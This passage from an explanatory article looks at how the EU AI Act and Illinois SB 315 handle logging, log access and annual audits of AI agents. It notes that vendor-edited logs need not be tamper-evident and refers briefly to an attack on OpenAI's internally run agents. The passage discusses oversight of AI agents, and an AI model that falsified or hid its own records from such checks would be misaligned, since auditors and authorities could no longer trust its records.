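The Act doesn't require hash chains, signatures, outside checkpoints or a second writer. A plain text file that the vendor can edit would satisfy Article 12 if it contained the right events. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter how they work, but this doesn't protect the log from the company that keeps it. The Act relies on penalties instead. According to EdLaw, supplying misleading information can cost a company up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. A fine that large deters companies only if the authority can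 tell that the log is false, which the readers in *Hearsay* often couldn't.

There is no standard query interface either. Article 74 mentions remote access through an API, which lets programs request data, but only for documentation and data sets. Article 21 gives the authority access to logs but doesn't specify a format, a search function or whether the authority can watch a running agent. Article 13 does require providers to explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, and an authority could ask for the same instructions.

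Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. Two are close to completion:

| Standard | Publisher | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging | The international standards bodies ISO and IEC | Final draft, at stage 50.20 since 28 August |
| prEN 18229-1, which covers logging | The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC | Under approval |

The European standard could matter more in law. If the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the requirements it covers. The international standard has no such effect by itself, though it may influence what vendors build. Zhao couldn't read either text, and until they are published, other buyers and auditors will have much the same difficulty finding out whether the standards will require tamper evidence. Zhao also objects, more broadly, that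 Article 12 requires recording without saying which records would settle a particular claim.

### Annual audits in Illinois

From 2028, Illinois SB 315 requires large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to undergo an independent audit every year. These audits take place whether or not anyone has complained, whereas the EU's authorities can demand a hiring agent's logs but might never do so.

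The Illinois law might require an audit of the model company in the hiring case, but not of the vendor or the retailer unless they were also large frontier developers. For agents that a developer runs internally, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack, a yearly audit could be more useful than the EU's high-risk rules if the auditor can choose which transcripts to read. An auditor who sees only policies and summaries could confirm that a developer has a monitoring procedure but not that its agents' records are complete.
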